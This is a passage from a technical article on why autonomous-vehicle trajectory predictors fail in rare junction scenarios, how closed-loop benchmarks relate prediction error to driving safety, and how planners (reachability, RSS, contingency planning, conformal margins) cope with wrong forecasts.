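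This method also has the outcome-selection problem. If a pedestrian makes a turn less likely, the model correctly lowers the turn's probability, and the driver turns anyway, the pedestrian counts as harmful even though the model used the information properly. Two other findings are harder to explain by outcome selection. The harmful effect was much stronger on new data than on the training data, which suggests overfitting. And when Jost and colleagues retrained the same models from different random starting points, the road users that helped differed considerably from copy to copy. They should have been largely the same if the models had learned what influences drivers.

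### What the training objective leaves out

A model trained on enough turning drivers can still fail to predict a turn, because its training doesn't reward predicting one. A model that predicts a single path tends towards a compromise between possible futures, and predicting several paths doesn't automatically avoid this. *Multiple Future Prediction Leveraging Synthetic Trajectories* (2020) reports that training every predicted path to match the one recorded future also produces averages. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026) describes a related failure, in which directly training a model that outputs a weighted mixture of paths often makes all the paths nearly identical.

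Engineers therefore commonly use a winner-take-all loss. For each recording, training adjusts only the predicted path k that came closest to the true one:

loss = −log(probability of path k) − Σ log(density that path k gives the true position at time t)

The other paths can specialise, which keeps them distinct. But with only six paths, all of them can end up covering common behaviour.

Suppose the oncoming car is still rolling towards the junction. Ninety-nine drivers in 100 continue straight on at various speeds, and one turns across the ego vehicle's lane. Five paths already cover different speeds for going straight. A sixth such path would reduce the best-path error by 0.3 metres for the 99%, while a turning path would reduce it by 20 metres for the 1%:

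gain from another straight path = 0.99 × 0.3 m ≈ 0.30 m

gain from a turning path = 0.01 × 20 m = 0.20 m

If paths are judged by distance, the sixth should go straight. With these figures, training would leave out any turn made by fewer than about 1.5% of drivers, fifteen times the 0.1% braking threshold used earlier. Recording ten times as many drivers would not change this, because the share of drivers making each manoeuvre would stay the same. Roelofs and colleagues observed the same tendency in models that predicted several speeds for one manoeuvre instead of different manoeuvres.

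A best-of-many loss can have the opposite effect on models that instead draw paths at random. In *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, Thiede and Brahma (2019) studied training that draws N paths and counts only the error of the closest one. With N = 1, the model tends towards the average path. With a large N, they argue, it learns roughly the square root of the true probability density, rescaled to sum to one, because an extra path barely reduces the error where the density is already high but can prevent a very large error where it is low.

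If the true probabilities are 99% and 1%, spread over equally large sets of paths, the square root turns the 1% into

√0.01 / (√0.01 + √0.99) ≈ 9%

A planner using this output would brake far too often. The distortion is weaker for smaller N. Thiede and Brahma confirmed it most clearly on a one-dimensional bell curve, so it may be weaker for whole paths. They also found that a correction calculated from separate data improved the fit on motorway and pedestrian recordings.

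An engineer can test whether the training objective is the cause by keeping the data and inputs the same and adding an output that predicts only "goes" or "waits". If that output gives a sensible probability of "goes" for drivers who turn, but none of the six predicted paths contains a turn, the network has the information and training on the path loss keeps it out of the predicted paths.

### Drivers who respond to one another

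The waiting driver's decision depends partly on what the ego vehicle does next. Suppose 60% of drivers go if the approaching car slows down and 2% go if it holds its speed, and that approaching cars slow down in a tenth of the recordings. A predictor that doesn't know the ego vehicle's plan can at best output the average:

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2% = 7.8%

The 7.8% figure is perfectly calibrated on the recordings but wrong for either plan. The correct figure is 2% if the planner holds its speed and 60% if it slows down. More recordings would not fix this, because they would only make the 7.8% estimate more precise.

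The obvious test is to supply the ego vehicle's future path, which Trajectron++ accepts as an input, and see whether the error falls. A lower error is hard to interpret, because in a recording the other driver may have influenced the ego vehicle. If the approaching ego vehicle slowed because the waiting car had begun to creep forward, its path reveals the waiting driver's decision instead of causing it. The model will then predict more accurately in the test than when a planner uses it to evaluate a plan that hasn't been carried out.

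Predicting all road users jointly removes some contradictions between their forecasts, but it can also let irrelevant road users' movements affect a forecast. In the deletion experiments, the joint version of Scene Transformer was more sensitive to deletions than the version that predicts each road user separately, with a relative change of 34.5% compared with 26.6%. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that joint training makes the model attend more to irrelevant road users.

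The recorded data may be part of the problem. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) reports that a road user's own past is usually enough to predict their movement, while interactions are rare and brief but can be crucial. It concludes that the established datasets are poorly suited to learning interactions, and that existing models can learn them from more suitable data. Jost and colleagues partly disagree, since they found that neighbours did influence the forecasts of the newer models they tested, though inconsistently.

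### Missing information and irreducible uncertainty

The recorded tracks don't show where the driver is looking, whether they are late for work, or whether they have noticed the ego vehicle. Abdel Madjid and colleagues add that drivers also speed, cross solid lines and run red lights, so a predictor cannot rule out a path just because it is illegal.

Irreducible uncertainty is the error that remains even for the best possible model. Let p be the predicted probability that a driver goes, and q the true share who go among all drivers who look the same in the input. Score each forecast by the squared difference between p and what happened, counting 1 for going and 0 for waiting. Then

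expected score = average of (p − q)² + average of q × (1 − q)

A better model can reduce the first term to zero, but the second depends only on the drivers and the input. If 30% of identical-looking drivers go, the second term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and no model can score lower. A model also can't rank these drivers by how likely they are to go, so the best possible AUC among them is 0.5.

A model can still be well calibrated on these drivers. If 30% of them go and the model outputs 30% for each one, its probabilities are correct, and the planner can act on them by slowing down. An AUC near chance on a set of similar-looking drivers therefore doesn't show that the model is at fault, but a predicted probability well below 30% would.

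The limit changes when the input does. Suppose a camera shows that half of these drivers are looking towards the ego vehicle, and that 10% of those go, against 50% of the others. The second term falls to

0.5 × (0.1 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17

and the best possible AUC rises from 0.5 to about 0.74. So "irreducible" always refers to a particular input at a particular moment.

An engineer can rarely calculate q, but can show that an error is avoidable by finding another model that does better with the same or less information. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues gave their models only the latest observation of each road user, as if the sensors had just detected it. MultiPath++ had an average error of 2.40 metres, even after training for this condition. MotionCNN had an error of 1.75 metres, although it doesn't receive the road user's speed. At least 0.65 metres of MultiPath++'s error was therefore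 avoidable, despite the missing past observations.

### Working through one failure

One driver pulling out despite a forecast of 0.5% doesn't prove the forecast was wrong, since drivers given that forecast should pull out about once in 200 times. To test the predictor, the engineer needs a group of similar encounters, chosen only by what the predictor could observe. The results below are invented. Suppose the group contains 2,000 encounters in which the car was stationary at the critical time, and the driver pulled out in 60 of them, or 3%.

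| Version of the predictor | Average predicted probability | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5% | 0.55 |
| Trained on ten times as much data | 2.8% | 0.57 |
| Same data, plus the driver's head direction | 2.9% | 0.70 |
| Same as above, forecasting one second later | 3.0% | 0.95 |

A calibration check compares the number of departures a model's probabilities imply with the number that occur. The original predictor's probabilities implied about 10, but there were 60. Chance doesn't explain a gap that large, so the model is at fault. If there had been 11, the probabilities would have been about right for the group, and the engineer would have had to look for information that distinguishes the drivers who depart.

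**Adding more recordings** raises the average probability almost to 3%, so the low figure came mainly from a shortage of examples. This conclusion holds only if the new data contain waiting and turning drivers in their natural proportions, because adding only turns would raise the probability even if the model had learned nothing. The model now predicts how often such drivers go, but it still can't identify which of them will. Its AUC hardly changes, and with 60 departures the margin of error is about 0.04 either way.

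**Adding inputs.** Head direction raises the AUC to 0.70, so part of the difficulty came from information missing from the tracks. No change would have meant either that head direction doesn't help at this junction or that the model failed to use it. Deleting parked cars from the same encounters would check for shortcuts, since the forecast should stay the same.

**Predicting later.** When the forecast is made a second later, most of the departing cars have started to move and the AUC is 0.95. This suggests that the earlier forecasts were mostly limited by what the drivers had shown by then, and that a bigger network probably wouldn't help much. The later forecast is useful to the engineer for this reason, though it comes too late for the planner. A model that is still wrong after the car is visibly moving has a different problem. This looks more like the cases Hugenholtz and colleagues found,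 in which the predicted order was wrong just before the real one became inevitable.

An engineer can compare the model with human forecasters by showing drivers the same encounters, stopped at the critical time, and asking for the probability that the car will go. One group sees only moving dots on a map, which is the predictor's input, and another sees the video. If the drivers who see only dots beat the model, the tracks contain a signal that the model isn't using. If only the video group beats it, the predictor needs richer input. If neither group does, the remaining uncertainty may be irreducible, although a future model could find something that people overlook.

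### What more data can cure

| Cause | Would more recordings of the same traffic help? |
|---|---|
| Rarity | Yes, but slowly for the rarest behaviour |
| Extrapolation | Only if they happen to include the unfamiliar situation |
| Shortcuts | Partly |
| Training objective | No, because the shares of common and rare behaviour stay the same |
| Unknown ego plan | No |
| Missing information | No, although they can improve calibration |

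The "partly" for shortcuts is based on an experiment in which Roelofs and colleagues trained models on 10% to 80% of Waymo's training data. With more data, the models became less sensitive to irrelevant road users, and this sensitivity fell proportionally more than their prediction error. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training also helped, but it only reduced the relative change from 25% to 22%.

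Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributes. Liu and Feng treat rarity as the main obstacle but doubt that collecting data is enough, pointing out that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours. However, people already have many years' experience of how others move before their first lesson. Hagenus and colleagues stress overfitting, while *You Mostly Walk Alone* stresses the choice of recordings. Jost and colleagues see a weakness in how models select information and try to fix it by changing the network. Rao and colleagues hold that scarce data, varied behaviour and distribution shift occur together in the rarest cases.

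None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes to one predictor's errors on one set of edge cases, so estimating each cause's share is still a matter of judgement. The 2023 benchmark can't be used to work out the shares either, because its small training sets, its extreme split and drivers who had not yet moved may all have lowered the scores.

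## Testing a predictor as part of a driving system

An engineer who knows why a predictor fails still has to find out whether its failures change how the vehicle drives. Most failures don't. If the forecast for a car parked on the far side of the junction is two metres out, the ego vehicle drives the same way it would with a perfect forecast. A few errors determine whether there is a crash, but the average error over all road users gives them no extra weight.

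### Equal errors, different outcomes

Suppose the scene contains the waiting car and a lorry driving away down the side street. The waiting car starts to pull out 1.5 seconds after the gap opens, accelerating at 2 m/s². At 4.3 seconds, when the ego vehicle would arrive, the car has moved 8 metres and blocks the lane. Two predictors forecast where both vehicles will be at that moment.

| | Error for the waiting car | Error for the lorry | Average error | What the ego vehicle does |
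|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0 m | 8 m | 4 m | Brakes at 2.5 m/s² and stops in time |
| Predictor B | 8 m | 0 m | 4 m | Holds its speed and hits the car |

Until the car enters the lane at 3.5 seconds, Predictor B forecasts that it will stay put. The ego vehicle is then 11 metres away and would have to brake at 8.5 m/s² to stop in time, which is close to the limit on a dry road. A delay of 0.2 seconds would make stopping in time impossible.

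Other drivers also react to how the planner acts on a forecast, so changing the predictor in a driving system changes the traffic it has to predict.

### Driving with eight predictors

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much this matters. They used SUMMIT, a simulator that fills real street maps with cars, cyclists and pedestrians that react to one another. They trained the learned predictors on traffic recorded in SUMMIT, so the simulated drivers were the same in training and in use. They chose ten predictors, but two ran too slowly to drive with. They tested each of the other eight in 50 scenarios with each of two planners. The simpler planner, RVO, treats every forecast as certain, while DESPOT allows for uncertainty and for other road users' reactions.

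The driving score combined safety, average speed and smoothness. DESPOT rarely crashed, so Tran and colleagues measured safety by how often the ego vehicle came within a metre of another road user.

On the recorded traffic, average displacement error did not correlate significantly with the driving score. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0 with RVO and +0.65 with DESPOT, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving. With DESPOT, higher error tended to go with better driving, but with eight predictors this could be chance. When Tran and colleagues measured the error during the drives instead, the correlations became about −0.77 and −0.51. They conclude that the difference between recorded and interactive traffic explains most of the mismatch between prediction error and driving score.

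The conclusion is more convincing for DESPOT than for RVO. With RVO, scoring the best of several predicted paths on the recordings improved the correlation almost as much as measuring the error during the drives (0.70 against 0.77). Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the interactive measurements, because a vehicle that brakes late may create confused situations that are hard to predict and also lower the driving score.

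Computing time also affected the driving score. When the DESPOT planner ran in real time, constant-velocity extrapolation, which takes about 1 millisecond per forecast, scored highest at 0.753. HiVT, a transformer and the most accurate of five models in the CRITERIA comparison, takes 24 milliseconds and scored 0.616. When Tran and colleagues slowed the simulation thirtyfold to give the planner more computing time, HiVT rose to 0.753, but extrapolation still scored 0.761. Faster hardware has probably reduced the disadvantage of slower predictors since 2023, but an engineer should still test a predictor on the vehicle's own computer.

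### The simple planner that won in 2023

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. They ran 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. In one version of the test, the other road users repeated their recorded movements, and in another, the other vehicles reacted by a simple rule. Scores run from 0 to 100, and an at-fault collision usually reduces a scenario's score to zero.

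The open-loop score in this comparison measures how closely the planner's planned path matches the one the human driver took. Unlike the errors discussed so far, it doesn't directly measure forecasts of other road users.

| Planner | Driving score, traffic replayed | Driving score, traffic reacts | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules only) | 76 | 77 | 38 |
| PlanCNN (best learned planner at driving) | 73 | 72 | 64 |
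| PDM-Open (learned, ignores other road users) | 50 | 54 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed (rules and simple forecasts) | 93 | 92 | 42 |
| Replay of the human driver's path | 94 | 80 | 100 |

The Intelligent Driver Model, a rule from 2000 for following the car in front at a safe distance, drove better than every learned planner in the comparison. PDM-Open imitated the human path most closely, even though it received no information about other road users. But it drove badly because small errors accumulated, and in one example the vehicle left the road.

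The planner PDM-Closed generates 15 possible paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It assumes that every other road user will keep a constant velocity, simulates each path against those forecasts and takes the one with the best score. If even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard. A hybrid version won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. Removing the forecasts lowered PDM-Closed's score in reacting traffic from 92 to 86, so even crude forecasts were useful. Dauner and colleagues did not try a learned predictor in this planner, so the comparison doesn't show whether one would have added more.

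PDM-Closed's score of 92 doesn't show that it drives better than a human. The human driver's own path scored only 80 in reacting traffic, partly because the simulated controller sometimes strayed from it. PDM-Closed also chooses its path with a formula much like the one nuPlan uses for scoring, and it never changes lanes. A planner can do very well on nuPlan's average score even with constant-velocity forecasts, in which a waiting car never starts to turn.

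### Low error and collisions, scene by scene

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) later tested newer predictors in *Measuring What Matters*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. They connected Wayformer, AutoBot and a third learned predictor, MTR, to the same planner and ran 9,059 scenarios from nuScenes, giving the planner six predicted paths for each road user.

For all three predictors, scenes with a lower average displacement error tended to have worse driving scores, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.40. Speed may explain much of this pattern, because errors in metres are small when traffic is slow, and slow trips score poorly on efficiency. The pattern therefore doesn't show that accurate forecasts cause bad driving. The collision figures are more useful. Displacement error had a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.12 with collisions, so it was almost no help in identifying the scenes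 in which the ego vehicle would crash.

Da and colleagues propose a replacement score that also rewards a wide spread of predicted paths in dangerous scenes. A classifier estimates the probability P that a scene is critical, and then

score = P × spread of the predicted paths − (1 − P) × displacement error

The idea suits the junction, where the planner needs at least one path on which the car turns. The improvement is small, though. The new score's correlation with driving performance was +0.22, +0.27 and +0.18 for the three predictors, so it accounts for 3% to 7% of the variation between scenes. Six paths that fan out across the pavement would also score well for spread without including the turn. The correlations compare scenes for one predictor at a time, so they don't establish that the score would pick the best of several predictors.

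### Collision scores and driving scores

Planners that go straight from sensor data to a planned path now have better open-loop tests than distance alone. NAVSIM takes a single planned path of four seconds, plays back the recorded traffic around it and calculates

NAVSIM score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

"No collision" means no collision that was the ego vehicle's fault. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in which the planner drives 220 short routes through simulated traffic that reacts to it. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results to compare how the two tests rank the same eight planners. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both tests put the planners in the same order.

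| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation with the Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|
| NAVSIM score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Stays on the road | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No collision | 0.45 |

Across seven planners, the correlation between distance from the human path and driving performance was −0.36. Larger errors went with worse driving, as expected, but with so few planners this could easily be chance, so the result is only weak evidence for or against a connection.

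The 0.90 is encouraging for ranking planners with little effort. It is less useful for judging safety, because the Bench2Drive score mostly rewards completing the route. Hitting another vehicle multiplies a route's score by 0.60, so a planner that does this once and still finishes can score 60 out of 100. By contrast, in the earlier calculation of when to brake, a crash counted as at least a thousand times as bad as a needless stop.

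The low correlation for collisions, 0.45, also needs careful interpretation. With eight planners, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. All eight avoided collisions in 97.8% to 99.5% of cases, so there is little difference between them to rank. One planner, SafeDrive, also lowers the correlation considerably. It had the best collision score but came fifth in Bench2Drive, and without it the published figures give a correlation of about 0.67.

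Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to its caution, which leads to penalties for slow driving. This is plausible, but they also state that the scoring protocol behind this comparison counts slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so the penalties can explain only part of the drop.

Open-loop scores may work better for comparing versions of the same model. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study which found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as models within one family grew. The relationship did not hold between different designs.

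### Closer to the human path, and still crashing

A planner can produce paths close to a human driver's and still crash. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of VaVAM, an end-to-end planner, in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets with realistic camera images. The planned paths were a median of 1.2 metres from the human driver's path in episodes that ended in a collision, and 2.0 metres in completed episodes.

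The finding comes from one planner in 34 scenes. If a crash ends an episode early, the vehicle has less time to drift from the human's route, which alone could explain why its plans stay close to that route. Either way, an engineer who ranked these episodes by distance from the human's route would have rated the ones with crashes as better driving.

Zhang and colleagues then smoothed each plan while keeping its end point. The average distance from the human path changed by about 3 centimetres, yet VaVAM's driving score in these scenes rose from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. Before smoothing, 44% of the planned positions required turning or acceleration beyond the simulator's limits, and afterwards almost none did. Much of the gain was in comfort. Across all 185 test scenes, VaVAM's comfort score rose from 14 to 97, but its no-collision score rose only from 52 to 54. In a second simulator, which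 doesn't score comfort, the share of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 18.0% to 15.2%.

Predictors have the same problem when a forecast path is jagged. If the forecast shows a waiting car jumping forward and back by 30 centimetres, the displacement error increases only slightly, but the planner may repeatedly brake and release.

### Systems without a separate predictor

A strictly end-to-end system outputs no forecast, so a tester can't calculate its AUC or calibration error and has to measure the vehicle's response instead. The tester can repeat the same approach many times, with the other driver pulling out at 1, 1.5 or 3 seconds, or not at all. Each set of runs can measure whether the ego vehicle stops, how hard it brakes and how often it slows for a driver who waits. These measurements correspond to a separate predictor's missed acceptances and false alarms.

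Such a test doesn't always show why the system failed. The system may not have detected the car, may have expected it to wait, or may have predicted the turn but planned badly. The cause matters a great deal for fixing the fault, though not for deciding whether the vehicle is safe enough.

Waymo has released WOD-E2E, a dataset of rare and difficult scenes for testing end-to-end planners. Human raters scored possible paths for each scene, and a planner receives a rating out of 10 that depends largely on how close its path comes to the rated ones. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a top rating of 8.06, for their own planner, VMA. They describe this as the best result on the benchmark.

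Sun and colleagues doubt that these ratings measure safety. They developed FluidTest, in which people compare the planned path with the path the human driver took and decide whether the plan adds a threat. They define 32 kinds of threat, based on California's driver handbook. AI agents then classify each reported threat, and people decide the cases the agents leave open. The test covered 151 WOD-E2E scenes and three planners: VMA, the classical end-to-end planner RAP, and Poutine, which builds on a vision-language model. Sun and colleagues had to rebuild Poutine because its developers had not released it.

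| Planner | Average distance from the human path over 5 s | Plans with any added threat | Plans with an added collision threat | Plans with poor driving quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% | 33% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% | 28% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% | 29% |

Of the planners compared, Poutine planned closest to the human path but added threats most often. Distance from the human path therefore didn't work for comparing planners, although within one planner's results, larger distances did go with more threats. Ratings did no better, since 40% of the plans in the highest rating band still added a threat.

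Two of the plans that received a perfect 10 resemble the junction. In one scene, the human driver gave way to a cyclist and the planner did not. In another, the driver stayed stopped for the full five seconds while RAP's plan crept into the intersection towards crossing traffic. Even a few metres of movement can be dangerous when a vehicle should be standing still, because it can put the vehicle in someone's way.

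The 65% includes threats to driving quality as well as collision threats, so it is not a crash rate. Between 9% and 17% of plans added a collision threat. No vehicle drove these plans. People judged them from camera images and were told to count possible future risks. The three annotators from the research team agreed on 79% of cases, but two outsiders were less consistent, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a lack of training. Using the human driver as the standard may also penalise a plan that is different but equally safe.

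The selection of scenes matters even more for edge cases like the one at the junction, where a car may or may not turn. Sun and colleagues left out scenes like this, where the future is obviously uncertain, to make the judgements reliable. FluidTest therefore shows that highly rated planners make unsafe plans even when the situation is fairly clear, but it provides little evidence about how they handle this kind of uncertainty.

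### What simulated road users leave open

Closed-loop tests need other road users, and every way of providing them has a flaw. Dauner and colleagues found that replayed drivers were too aggressive, because they keep to their recorded movements even if the ego vehicle is in the way, and that drivers following a simple rule were too passive. Sun and colleagues warn of the same bias toward passivity in simulators where other drivers always yield. A planner can learn to exploit such drivers and improve its score by pushing into every gap.

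More realistic simulated drivers require a model of how people behave, which is itself a predictor and has the same difficulty with rare behaviour as the predictor under test. Suppose one real driver in 1,000 pulls out after the critical time, but only one simulated driver in 100,000 does. A million simulated encounters then contain about 10 late turns instead of 1,000. If both models were trained on the same recordings, they may also miss the same behaviours. If no simulated driver turns across a 3-second gap, the test will not reveal that the predictor never expects such a turn.

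Engineers can add the missing behaviour by hand. HUGSIM has difficulty levels in which some road users drive aggressively and may try to cause a collision. Zhang and colleagues' smoothing raised VaVAM's score by 36 points on the easy scenes but by only 1 to 3 points on the two hardest levels, so an average over all scenes would overstate how much it helped against such drivers.

Scripted behaviour can test how the vehicle responds, but it can't show how often the behaviour occurs. The two figures have to come from different places:

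crashes per waiting driver = share of drivers who pull out late × share of late turns that end in a crash

The first share has to come from recorded traffic, but a simulator can estimate the second. In the earlier invented example, the manufacturer could allow 5 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per waiting driver, and one driver in 1,000 pulled out late, so the vehicle may crash in at most one of every 20,000 late turns. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 late turns without a crash, which is feasible in simulation but not on a test track.

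Those 60,000 turns have to vary as real ones do. Some drivers hesitate, stop halfway across the lane or accelerate when they notice the approaching car. If the script contains only smooth, decisive turns, running it 60,000 times provides hardly more evidence than running it once. Tran and colleagues also gave their planners perfect information about every road user's position, as nuPlan does, so a vehicle with noisy sensors may react later on the road than it did in the simulator.

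## Planning safely when the prediction may be wrong

Even a long series of simulations will miss some wrong forecasts, so engineers also design planners to handle them. At the junction, a planner can prepare for everything the waiting car could do, keep a safe manoeuvre available for each predicted future, add a safety margin based on past prediction errors, or drive more cautiously when the predictor seems unreliable. All of these methods rely on assumptions that can fail in an edge case.

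### Preparing for everything the driver could do

A worst-case planner uses the waiting car's reachable set, which contains every position the car could reach by a given time, within stated limits on its speed and acceleration. The planner accepts a plan only if the ego vehicle can stay out of that set, by stopping if necessary, regardless of how likely the other driver is to turn.

Suppose the waiting car is 4 metres from the ego vehicle's lane, and the ego vehicle has to drive 7 metres from entering the contested space to clearing it. The danger begins at the last point from which the ego vehicle could still stop. To pass safely at a steady speed v, it has to get from there to the far side before the waiting car could reach the lane:

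v / (2a) + 7 / v ≤ √(2 × 4 / w)

where a is the hardest braking the planner allows itself and w is the highest acceleration it expects of the waiting car. The result depends heavily on these two limits.

| Ego vehicle's braking | Waiting car's assumed maximum acceleration | What the ego vehicle can do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² | Hold 50 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 2 m/s² | Not pass at any steady speed |
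| 6 m/s² | 2 m/s² | Hold 50 km/h |
| 6 m/s² | 3 m/s² | Pass at just under 48 km/h |
| 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² | Not pass at any steady speed |

An ordinary car can pull away at 3 m/s² or more. A planner that allows for this, but limits its own braking to 3 m/s², has to stop for the waiting car and must start braking 32 metres before the contested space. A planner that assumes the driver will wait wouldn't slow down. Stopping and then accelerating again at 2 m/s² adds about 6 seconds to the trip, plus the time spent stopped.

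Most of these stops would probably be unnecessary. According to Mertens, Ruof and colleagues (2024) in *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections*, drivers at a stop sign are likely to cross when the gap is longer than about 6 seconds. A left turn across oncoming traffic is a slightly different decision, but the gap here is only 4.3 seconds.

An engineer can save the lost time by assuming that the other driver accelerates more gently, but a real driver may exceed the assumed limit. Suppose the planner assumes at most 1 m/s² and holds 50 km/h, and the waiting car pulls out at 2 m/s² just after the ego vehicle has passed the 32-metre mark. The car reaches the lane 2 seconds later, shortly before the ego vehicle gets there. The guarantee no longer holds, but the ego vehicle can still stop in time if it reacts within half a second and brakes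 at 3.8 m/s². A planner that already counts on braking at 6 m/s² has much less margin. At 48 km/h, it would have to react within 0.3 seconds, even with full braking at 8 m/s².

Engineers often add traffic rules to the physical limits. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a check by Stahl and Diermeyer that uses rule-based reachable sets to verify a planned path while the vehicle is driving. At the junction, the rules require the waiting driver to give way, so the rule-based set ends at the edge of the ego vehicle's lane. The ego vehicle then never has to slow down, but it isn't protected if the driver turns illegally.

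Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns such expectations into formulas. One of them sets the distance that a following car must keep:

safe distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the follower's speed and u the leader's. The follower may accelerate at a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b or harder, while the leader brakes at no more than B. With both cars at 50 km/h, a response time of 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the distance is 34 metres.

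RSS also lets a driver with the right of way expect others to yield, but requires that driver to try to avoid a crash once somebody clearly won't. In a simplified version for the junction, the ego vehicle holds its speed as long as the other car could still stop short of the lane. If the other car accelerates at 2 m/s² and can brake at 3 m/s², it can still stop in time if it starts braking within the first 1.5 seconds of its 2-second run-up. If it sets off 2 seconds after the gap opens, the ego vehicle is only 11 metres away when it has to brake, slightly too close to stop even at 8 m/s². RSS doesn't delay the ego vehicle when other drivers wait, but if one of them breaks the rules, the ego vehicle may crash even though it isn't to blame.

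### One first action for several futures

Contingency planning uses the forecast without committing to a single version of it. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a contingency as a "known unknown", an event that is possible but that nobody can predict with certainty. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, plan for such events as follows:

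1. The predictor outputs several possible paths for each road user, with probabilities.
2. For each path, the planner calculates a driving corridor, which contains the positions the ego vehicle can reach without hitting that road user.
3. The planner merges corridors that overlap enough and keeps only the positions they share, so a merged corridor is safe for every path it covers.
4. It plans one continuation for each remaining corridor. All continuations start with the same steering and braking, and may differ only after a moment called the branching time.
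5. The ego vehicle carries out the first action, observes what the others do, and repeats the process.

The planner looks for the set of continuations with the lowest value of

Σ (probability of continuation s × cost of continuation s)

where the cost covers such things as comfort and progress. Each continuation must avoid a collision however improbable it is. A turning path therefore requires a safe continuation at a probability of 0.05% just as it does at 0.5%, and the planner can tolerate badly calibrated probabilities as long as the path is in the forecast.

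At the junction, the shared first action could be to brake at 1 m/s² for 2 seconds and then hold 43 km/h. This moves the critical time from 2.0 to 2.9 seconds, so the predictor has almost a second longer to observe the waiting car. If the driver keeps waiting and the ego vehicle then speeds up again, the manoeuvre delays the ego vehicle by only 0.4 seconds.

If the car still hasn't moved after 2.9 seconds and the forecast still includes a turn, the planner must brake, or it will have no safe way to continue if the car turns. A contingency planner whose forecast always includes a turn is therefore nearly as cautious as a worst-case planner. It saves time only when the predictor leaves out the turn, and then it is unprotected if the car does turn.

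Sometimes none of the predicted paths matches what a vehicle does. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows a case from nuPlan in which a vehicle turned left at a busy intersection, while every path from GameFormer, a transformer-based predictor, showed it changing lanes to the right. A planner that had prepared for all of those paths would still have been unprepared for the turn. Bouzidi and colleagues warn against dropping improbable paths to save computing time, but their method can preserve only paths that the predictor has supplied.

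The branching time can also be wrong. If the planner assumes that the driver's choice will be clear after 1 second and it isn't, the vehicle has to commit too early. *RACP* (2024) warns that a wrong estimate can produce an overconfident plan that ends in a collision. Its planner updates the probabilities as new observations come in.

A planner can guard against paths the prediction missed by checking its fallback plan against reachable sets, which cover everywhere other road users could go, instead of against predictions. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), which deals with road users hidden from view, the vehicle follows an optimistic plan only if it will still have a safe fallback after the next step, whatever the others do. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback from the previous step. The vehicle always has a safe fallback if it starts with one and the reachable sets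 leave nothing out. In practice, the sets leave out movements that break traffic rules, so an illegal turn can still make the fallback unsafe.

### Margins drawn from past errors

Conformal prediction adds a margin to the forecast and states how often the true position will fall inside it. The engineer runs the predictor on n recorded cases that it did not train on, measures each error and sorts the errors by size. To cover a share 1 − δ of future cases, the engineer takes the error with rank

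k = (n + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

and draws a circle of that radius around each new forecast. With 999 recorded cases and a target of 95%, k is 950. If the new case comes from the same traffic as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 950. This works for any predictor, however poor, but a poor predictor needs a large circle.

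*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nuScenes with six-second constant-velocity forecasts. Using 1,000 recorded cases and a target of 90%, average coverage was 90.1% with a radius of 24 metres. A circle of that size around the waiting car would block the junction, though a learned predictor should need a smaller one.

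The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. When Long and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 different samples, only 55% of the samples gave a radius that covered at least 90% of the remaining cases. Stricter versions of the method, which take a somewhat larger error from the sorted list, raised that share to between 89% and 100%, with radii of 25 to 27 metres.

For edge cases, the averaging causes a bigger problem. Suppose that 1% of all cases are edge cases, and that the circles contain the true position in 96% of ordinary cases and in no edge case at all. Then

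overall coverage = 0.99 × 96% + 0.01 × 0% = 95.04%

The method has met its 95% guarantee overall while failing on every edge case. In general, it can miss up to a fraction δ/p of edge cases, where δ is the failure rate the guarantee allows (here 5%) and p is the share of edge cases in traffic.

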